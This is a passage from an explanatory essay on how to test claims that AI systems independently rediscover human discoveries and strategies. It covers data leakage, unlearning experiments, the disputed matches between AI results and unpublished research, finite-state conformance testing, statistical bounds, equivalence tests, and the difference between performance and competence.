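| Talkie, conversational version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger set of examples | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Some of the answers about later events may have been inferred from the question rather than leaked. But a low rate of such answers is only limited evidence against leaks, because these models also fail to recall much of the text they were meant to learn from. An average over all kinds of events is also a poor guide to whether a particular theory leaked, since a single misdated physics book could contain all of general relativity. A researcher running the Einstein Test would need to search the training text for the theory and ask the model about it directly.

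Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. Papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, although its books also cover science. All the text is in English, while Einstein and many other leading physicists of the period published in German. If such a model failed to find relativity, the reason might be that its training text contained too little physics.

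### Choosing the evidence

A prompt can contain part of the discovery even when the training data is clean. The elevator thought experiment Hla supplied is the clearest example, because it leads directly to the equivalence principle.

A prompt can also help a model more subtly, through the choice of which real experiments to mention. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* points out that many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether and assumed that something hid its effects. Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it become shorter. Textbooks, however, often present the 1887 result as the end of the ether. A prompt that singles out this experiment as a crisis gives the model a hint about which of many puzzles to take seriously.

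A small shift in Mercury's orbit raises the same problem. Astronomers before Einstein preferred to attribute it to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. General relativity explains the shift without such a planet, so listing it among the facts that a new theory of gravity must explain rules out Vulcan.

The choice of which observations to include in a prompt can itself reveal information. Suppose, for illustration, that physics in 1911 had 100 unexplained observations and that three of them turned out to matter. There are 161,700 ways to choose three from 100, so a prompt that lists only the right three supplies log₂ 161,700, or about 17 bits, of information, as much as the answers to 17 well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

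Testers could measure the effect by running the same model twice, once with the three observations alone and once with all 100. They could also ask someone who doesn't know the later theory to write the prompt, though it would be hard to find a physicist who doesn't know about relativity.

### Can a language model make the leap?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models would fail Hassabis's test for a deeper reason. The argument uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction is working out what follows from a rule, induction is finding a general rule in many examples, and abduction is inventing an explanation for a surprising result.

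Zahavy thinks induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory left almost no prediction error to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity acts on all bodies in proportion to their inertia, as Newton's theory assumes. A system that improves by reducing its prediction errors would have had little reason to replace that theory, and might instead have added a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit. Zahavy also thinks deduction could not have supplied the starting assumptions, but that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had by 1915.

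That leaves abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease. He argues that they lack "manipulative abduction", in which a person acts on an imagined situation and finds an explanation that nobody has yet put into words, as Einstein did when he imagined how it would feel to fall freely or stand in an accelerating elevator. Zahavy suggests that AI would need an interactive simulation of the physical world to do the same.

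Critics have mostly disputed the inference that anyone who discovers general relativity must do so the way Einstein did. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two earlier replies. Zheng-Xin notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum theory. Farmer argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which a diagram can reveal without any bodily experience. The equivalence principle may be an example, since it identifies gravitational mass with inertial mass.

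Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in units of hν. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy, and Planck changed its assumptions without needing to imagine any sensations. The example is good evidence that abduction doesn't always need a body, but it is less convincing as a case of abduction without induction, because Planck found a formula that fitted new measurements before he looked for assumptions that would produce it.

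They agree with Zahavy that language models lack something, but they think the missing element is a physical penalty for being wrong, which would force a system to give up a failing rule. As evidence, they cite results in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% on harder causal problems while the spread of their output probabilities hardly changed. These results show that the models were poor at noticing their own errors, but not that the remedy must be physical, since a program that tests and rejects an answer can also make a model revise it.

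The experiment is still needed despite these arguments. Zahavy predicts that a language model will fail the Einstein Test. A clean pass would refute that prediction, but a failure by a model as weak as Hla's would hardly support it.

### Removing a result from a modern model

Researchers could take a strong modern model and remove the result they want it to rediscover, instead of training a weak model on old text. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes doing this with unlearning, which is further training that makes a model forget selected material. Researchers would remove a theorem or algorithm along with its paraphrases, the intermediate results that lead to it, and any chain of facts from which the model could easily reconstruct it. They would then ask the model to rederive the result from only basic axioms and tools, and check its answer with a proof checker or hidden tests.

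Deciding how much to unlearn is difficult because removing too little leaves clues, while removing every step that leads to a theorem may leave nothing to derive it from. For general relativity, the clues would include black holes, modern cosmology and the corrections that satellite navigation needs. Unlearning has to find and remove all of these, whereas a model trained on old text was never exposed to them.

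Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on 20 well-known algorithms in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*. They trained three small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to answer questions about each algorithm without revealing it. They then gave the models programming problems that required a method as fast as that algorithm. A model could run code, submit a solution and receive comments from a second copy of itself if the solution failed. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for five of the algorithms.

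| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, no hint | Gemma-4-12B, no hint | Gemma-4-12B, step-by-step hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huffman (compressing data) | 93.8 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 55.5 | 88.3 | 100 |
| Moore vote (finding a majority) | 0 | 0 | 87.5 |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (searching text) | 0 | 0 | 85.9 |
| Strassen (multiplying matrices) | 0 | 0 | 88.3 |

Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any of the three models. The recovered algorithms tended to be simpler, although the Moore vote is an exception. It needs only a few lines of code, but the idea behind it isn't obvious.

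Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent, because some knowledge of the algorithms probably survived unlearning. The high rates for Huffman and Dijkstra could well come from that surviving knowledge. The prompt also helped, since it specified how fast a solution had to be, which implied that one existed. But the models' true ability could be higher than the measured rates if unlearning damaged their reasoning about these problems. Their success with detailed hints shows that they could still write the code, but it leaves open whether they could still search for the idea.

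In a simpler experiment that left the models themselves unchanged, Zhao and colleagues blocked words connected with an algorithm's name while the model wrote, and recovery rates fell by 19% to 39%. This suggests that the original models often solved the problems by recalling a named method. Blocking words may also interrupt the model's reasoning, so blocking equally common but unrelated words would be a useful control.

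### A hypothesis about bacteria

Testing a model on an unpublished discovery is another safeguard, because the answer should be absent from even a current model's training data. In 2025, microbiologists at Imperial College London tried this with Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses.

The microbiologists, led by José Penadés and Tiago Costa, study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting viruses called phages. They wanted to know why nearly identical cf-PICIs turn up in different bacterial species when most phages infect only a narrow range. Their experiments had shown that a cf-PICI builds its own protein shell and attaches tails from different phages, and that the tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter. The co-scientist received a short introduction to the problem and ranked essentially this explanation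 first.

In 2023 the same laboratory had published part of the answer in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, whose title states that these elements take tails from phages. The new step was that they use tails from phages of several species, which would explain why they are so widespread. This step still required inference, but much less than starting from the observation alone.

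### A system resembling CRISPR

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude.

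CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

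An AI system's result could match unpublished work in at least four ways, and more than one may apply to the same case.

| Explanation | AI co-scientist | CRISPR-like system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coincidence | More likely if only a few explanations were plausible | Unlikely unless both teams searched similar data |
| Shared sources | The 2023 paper on phage tails | DNA databases |
| Human steering | People who knew the answer wrote the introduction | Mestre's preferred explanation |
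| Data leakage | No known route for the unpublished result | The Copenhagen team had shared its work with Claude |

If Anthropic's reply is correct, it rules out the two most obvious forms of leakage, but it doesn't address steering or shared sources. If one unusual enzyme system stands out in a database, two competent searches will probably both find it. The match would then be evidence that the system is really there, but only weak evidence about how either team found it.

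The agents' instructions and records would help determine how much people steered the search. If someone told the agents which family of enzymes to examine, they found less on their own than if they chose it themselves. Comparing the two teams' mistakes would help test for leakage. Correct sequences would match under any of the explanations, but copying would be much more likely if both teams had wrongly included the same unrelated sequences or drawn the same arbitrary boundary around the family.

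Researchers could repeat the co-scientist experiment with an introduction written by a microbiologist who doesn't know the result, both with and without the 2023 paper. If the system still ranked the right explanation first without the paper, the case for an independent discovery would be much stronger.

### A problem that nobody had solved

AI can make new discoveries, whether or not these matches are examples. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. There was no published solution for it to recall, and mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how it was found.

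The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors on the planetary study, called the Erdős result a genuine conceptual advance, according to 科技日报. In his view, the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions and combined ideas from the existing literature. An expert could trace which steps of such a proof have precedents, but Erdős posed the problem, so the result doesn't test whether AI would have come up with it.

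## How the tests compare and what each can establish

Training a model only on texts written before a discovery can rule out that the model copied it, but doesn't show which rule the model learned. The other tests have similar gaps. The table lists what passing each test can rule out and what remains possible.

| Test | Rival explanation it can exclude | Explanation it leaves open | Case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
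| Agreement on ordinary cases | Chance or incompetence | Any rule that matches the target in ordinary situations | AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences |
| Diagnostic cases | A particular rival, such as a memorised opening | Another rule that gives the same answers in those cases | The Nim agent that knew the first move but not the next |
| Edited situations | Reliance on a cue that usually accompanies the right one | If the system fails, trouble with an unfamiliar scene | Pong with a motionless opponent, and Breakout with a red paddle |
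| Adversarial search | Mistakes that this adversary could find | Mistakes that a retrained adversary would find | KataGo's circular groups |
| Forced deviation with a control | A reaction to any disturbance | A habit that happens to fit both the deviation and the control | Pricing algorithms that also answered price rises with price wars |
| Adaptation to new tasks | A method that works only for the original task | If the system fails, knowledge that the new tasks didn't draw on | The orbit and Othello transformers |
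| Internal intervention | Information that is present but unused | A different algorithm that uses the same information | Planned routes in Sokoban |
| Leakage controls | Recall of the known answer | Hints in the prompt or the design | Recall audits, and the elevator in the prompt to a pre-1900 model |

A failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass. One reproducible wrong answer shows that the agent's behaviour does not match the human strategy over any range of inputs that includes that case, while a pass rules out only the rival explanations that predicted a failure. But researchers can seldom identify the cause from the failure alone, so they learn more by combining tests. With KataGo, adversarial search found the losing positions, and small edits to the board then tied the error to the closed ring of stones.

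The tests also support different claims. Internal interventions can support mechanistic equivalence and leakage controls can support independence from human sources, but even a perfect result on one test cannot replace the other test.

### What a finite test can prove

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore showed that no finite experiment can identify a black-box machine of unknown size. The experimenter can observe such a machine's inputs and outputs, but not its workings. Moore considered finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states. The current state and the input determine the output and the next state.

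Lee and Yannakakis explain in *Conformance Testing* that for any test sequence, one can construct a different machine that gives the same outputs on that sequence. For example, a machine needs only two states to report, after each binary digit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Another machine could follow the same rule for 1,000 digits and then answer "even" forever. No test on strings of 1,000 digits or fewer could distinguish the two machines.

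The rival machine needs many extra states to keep track of how many digits it has read. A tester who knew that the machine was small could therefore rule it out. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, turned this idea into a practical method. Suppose the known machine has n states and the unknown one has at most m, where m is at least n. The tester does the following:

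1. Find input sequences that reach every state of the known machine and try every possible input there.
2. Extend each sequence with every string of up to m − n further inputs, including none.
3. Add inputs that tell the known machine's states apart.
4. Run all the resulting sequences on the unknown machine, starting from its initial state each time.

Chow proved that if all the outputs match, the two machines are equivalent on every input sequence, however long. Chow's purpose was to check a software design, but the theorem applies equally when the known machine is a human rule and the unknown one is a learned system.

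For the odd-or-even rule, if the unknown machine has at most two states, three strings are enough: 00, 100 and 110. The string 100, for example, checks that a 1 takes the machine from "even" to "odd" and that a 0 then leaves it there. A two-state machine that reports correctly after every digit of these three strings will be right about a string of a billion digits. But each extra state the unknown machine might have doubles the number of strings needed. With up to 12 states the tester needs 3,072, and with up to 42 about 3.3 trillion.

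The third step matters because a machine can give the right answer and still move to the wrong state, so the mistake appears only later. In a process-control design with five states, Chow found an error that a test of every input in every state could have missed. Finding it took at most 48 sequences, averaging three inputs each, on the assumption that the correct machine had no extra states.

The tester needs a basis for choosing the bound m. Chow left it to human judgement, and Lee and Yannakakis adopt the usual assumption that faults don't add states. That assumption is reasonable for a device that engineers built from a known design, but it is hard to justify for a trained network, since nobody built the network from the human rule. The computer's memory limits the number of states, but Peleska (2008) notes that this limit is far too large for equivalence testing to be practical. A network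 that carried just 100 bits of memory from one move to the next could have 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰.

Chow's theorem also requires a machine that always responds to the same inputs in the same way. An agent that keeps learning during the test breaks this condition, and so does a language model that picks its words partly at random.

Some learned systems are small enough to check completely. One pair of pricing algorithms had only 225 possible states, and researchers could trace them all because they had the algorithms' tables. Moore's result doesn't limit this kind of check, because it applies only to a tester who can't look inside the system. The two networks that added numbers modulo 59 got all 3,481 possible sums right, which shows that they give the same answers as modular addition on every input, but not how they compute them.

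### What a random sample can show

When there are too many situations to check, a tester can sample them. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 positions independently at random, and the agent agrees with the target rule on all of them. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The probability of a clean result is 5% when p, the rate at which the agent disagrees with the rule, is 0.0998%. A higher rate would make a clean result less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent disagrees with the rule in fewer than about 0.1% of such positions.

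The rule of three is a shortcut that gives almost the same answer. After n trials without an event, the upper bound is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If a surgeon's first 30 patients all do well after an operation, its complication rate could still be 10%.

A disagreement rate of 0.1% can matter in a long game. If the rate is exactly 0.1% and each move is independent of the others, the probability of at least one disagreement in a 250-move game is

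1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ = 22%

Moves are probably not independent, because an awkward group of stones may stay on the board for many moves. If disagreements cluster in a few games, fewer games will contain any. The average is 0.25 disagreements per game either way, so the share of games affected can't exceed 25%. To get that share below 1%, assuming independent moves, the tester would need a clean sample of about 74,500 positions.

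The 22% is a cautious upper bound, not a forecast. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out that upper bounds can backfire when used in further predictions. They recommend starting from a prior, a distribution expressing what one already knows about the rate. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, 3,000 clean positions leave a 7.7% chance of a disagreement in the next 250. Another standard prior, which gives more weight to rates near zero, puts the chance at 3.9%. Neither prior uses any knowledge of Go or neural networks, and the gap between their results supports Winkler and colleagues' advice to use the information one has.

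These calculations apply only to positions drawn in the same way as the sample, so they give no bound for positions that an opponent chooses. If each of the 3,000 positions came from a different ordinary game of KataGo's, its developer's estimate implies that fewer than three on average would come from a game with a large ring of stones whose survival was in doubt. Even in those games, the ring might not have formed by the sampled position. The adversary, however, could steer game after game towards such a ring.

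An unsuccessful adversarial search can't fill this gap with a percentage, because the next adversary isn't a random draw from a known population. The tester can report only how hard the adversary searched, for instance how much computation it used and whether it trained against the latest version of the system.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Testers often compare two scores instead of counting disagreements. Suppose an agent makes the target rule's move in 18 of 20 ordinary positions and 16 of 20 edited ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but the edits may still have had an effect. A rough 90% confidence interval for the drop in agreement runs from −8 to 28 percentage points, so the agent may have lost none of its agreement with the rule or more than a quarter of it.

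Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. Such a result can mean that there is no difference large enough to matter, or that the sample was too small or too variable to reveal one. The contamination check on AI research agents, for example, used groups too small to tell which was the case.

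A better method is an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that statistics can never show that a difference is exactly zero, but can show that it is smaller than a chosen margin. In the example, the tester might decide beforehand that a change of less than five percentage points doesn't matter. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that agreement fell by at least five points and one against the hypothesis that it rose by at least five. If the tests reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the scores are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −5 and +5 points.

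With the original 40 positions, the agent fails this test badly. With 2,000 positions of each kind and agreement of 90% and 89%, the interval would run from about −0.6 to 2.6 points, and the agent would pass.

Narrower equivalence margins require larger samples. Lakens calculates the sample needed for an 80% chance of showing that two groups with the same true average are equivalent. A margin of 0.4 standard deviations requires 108 observations per group, and a margin of 0.1 requires 1,713.

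The clean sample of 3,000 positions also serves as a one-sided equivalence test. With a margin of 0.1% set in advance, the agent would barely pass. A single disagreement would have raised the upper bound to 0.16%, and the agent would have failed. A tester who chose the margin afterwards could have picked 0.2% and reported a pass in both cases.

By convention, drug researchers treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Learned agents have no standard margin, so researchers have to justify their own. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking how large a difference would change a theory or a decision. For psychologists who have no such figure, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that their resources allow them to detect. This would be a poor choice for rediscovery claims, because a team with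 the resources to test only a few positions would get a wide margin, making the test easier to pass.

The margin should be narrower than the gap between the target rule and its rivals. In the invented example of 1,000 positions, the rival rule agreed with the target on 95%, so a tester who accepted up to 6% disagreement would have to declare the rival equivalent to the human strategy. The simplest solution is to set a separate margin for the diagnostic cases.

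### When a failure doesn't show a different strategy

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude from a failure that a system lacks the human strategy. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". People also lose track of long sentences because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar.

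Psychologists have long had to distinguish lacking an ability from being unable to show it. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats. They apparently know something about falling but can't control their hands well enough to show it. Chimpanzees can't speak, perhaps only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language instead. It learned some words but not the grammar. Because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, this was stronger evidence of a limited ability to learn language than the inability to speak.

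Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- **Give the machine a human limit.** Tiny changes to a photograph can fool a network without people noticing. When researchers made networks view images through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them also tended to fool people who had only a brief look.
- **Give people the machine's limit.** Some networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance.
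- **Fit the task to each.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but only because the researchers had chosen the patches for people. With patches chosen for networks, their accuracy collapsed too.

Some failures remain after such checks. In one study, nine image networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, although they easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape was inside another. People find the task trivial, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and poor visual acuity couldn't explain the result. Firestone accepts this as a real difference between people and the networks.

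The Breakout agent's collapse when the paddle and ball turned red is probably a performance failure. KataGo's trouble with rings is harder to explain that way, because extra search, the obvious remedy for limited thinking time, didn't always fix it.

An agent may also know something and not act on it. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar et al., 2026) compared eight language models with people learning unfamiliar video games. The models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. On later wins, the median for people was 32 steps, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one in their written reasoning. This repetition faded in larger models of one family and was almost absent in another, so it doesn't seem to be a necessary feature of how such models learn. The first-win scores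 alone would have made the models look more like people than they were, and the later scores alone wouldn't have shown that some models had found the shorter route.

People depart from their own rules as well. A pupil who understands carrying in addition will sometimes forget to do it. People might therefore fail a test that compares an agent with a flawless version of the target rule. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. The remedy is to give people the same diagnostic cases. The tests using altered Atari games are among the few described here that did so.

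A determined defender could explain away every failure by appealing to performance limits. Such an explanation should be accepted only if the defender names a specific limit and the failure shrinks when a researcher removes it. Successes need the same scrutiny, since search alone may explain the Hex agent's early defence of its bridges.

Even when an agent's failure can be justifiably excused, the excuse preserves only part of a rediscovery claim. An agent that has the right rule but can't see a red ball may still be mechanistically similar to people in ordinary games. But it isn't behaviourally equivalent to them over a range that includes red balls, which matters to anyone who has to rely on it.

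### What a rediscovery report should state

A reader needs at least the following information to judge a rediscovery claim:

1. **The target rule**, in enough detail to give an answer in every tested situation, and whether the researchers chose it before or after seeing what the system did.
2. **The claim**, which may be a match in the observed cases, behavioural equivalence over a stated range, or mechanistic equivalence at a stated level of detail.
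3. **The system**, including its version, whether it used search, whether it was still learning, and how many separate training runs gave the same result.
4. **The rival rules**, with the number of diagnostic cases for each. Results on these cases should appear separately from overall agreement.
5. **The choice of situations**, whether by random sampling, by hand or by an adversary. For an adversary, the report should include how much training it had and against which version.
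6. **The uncertainty**, as an upper bound on disagreement or a confidence interval, together with any equivalence margin and the reason for choosing it in advance.
7. **The controls**, such as an untrained network, a deviation in the opposite direction, or people facing the same cases.
8. **The possible leaks**, covering the training data, the prompt, the tools and the design, and which of them the researchers checked.
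9. **The failures**, including any that the researchers blame on a performance limit, with the result of removing that limit.
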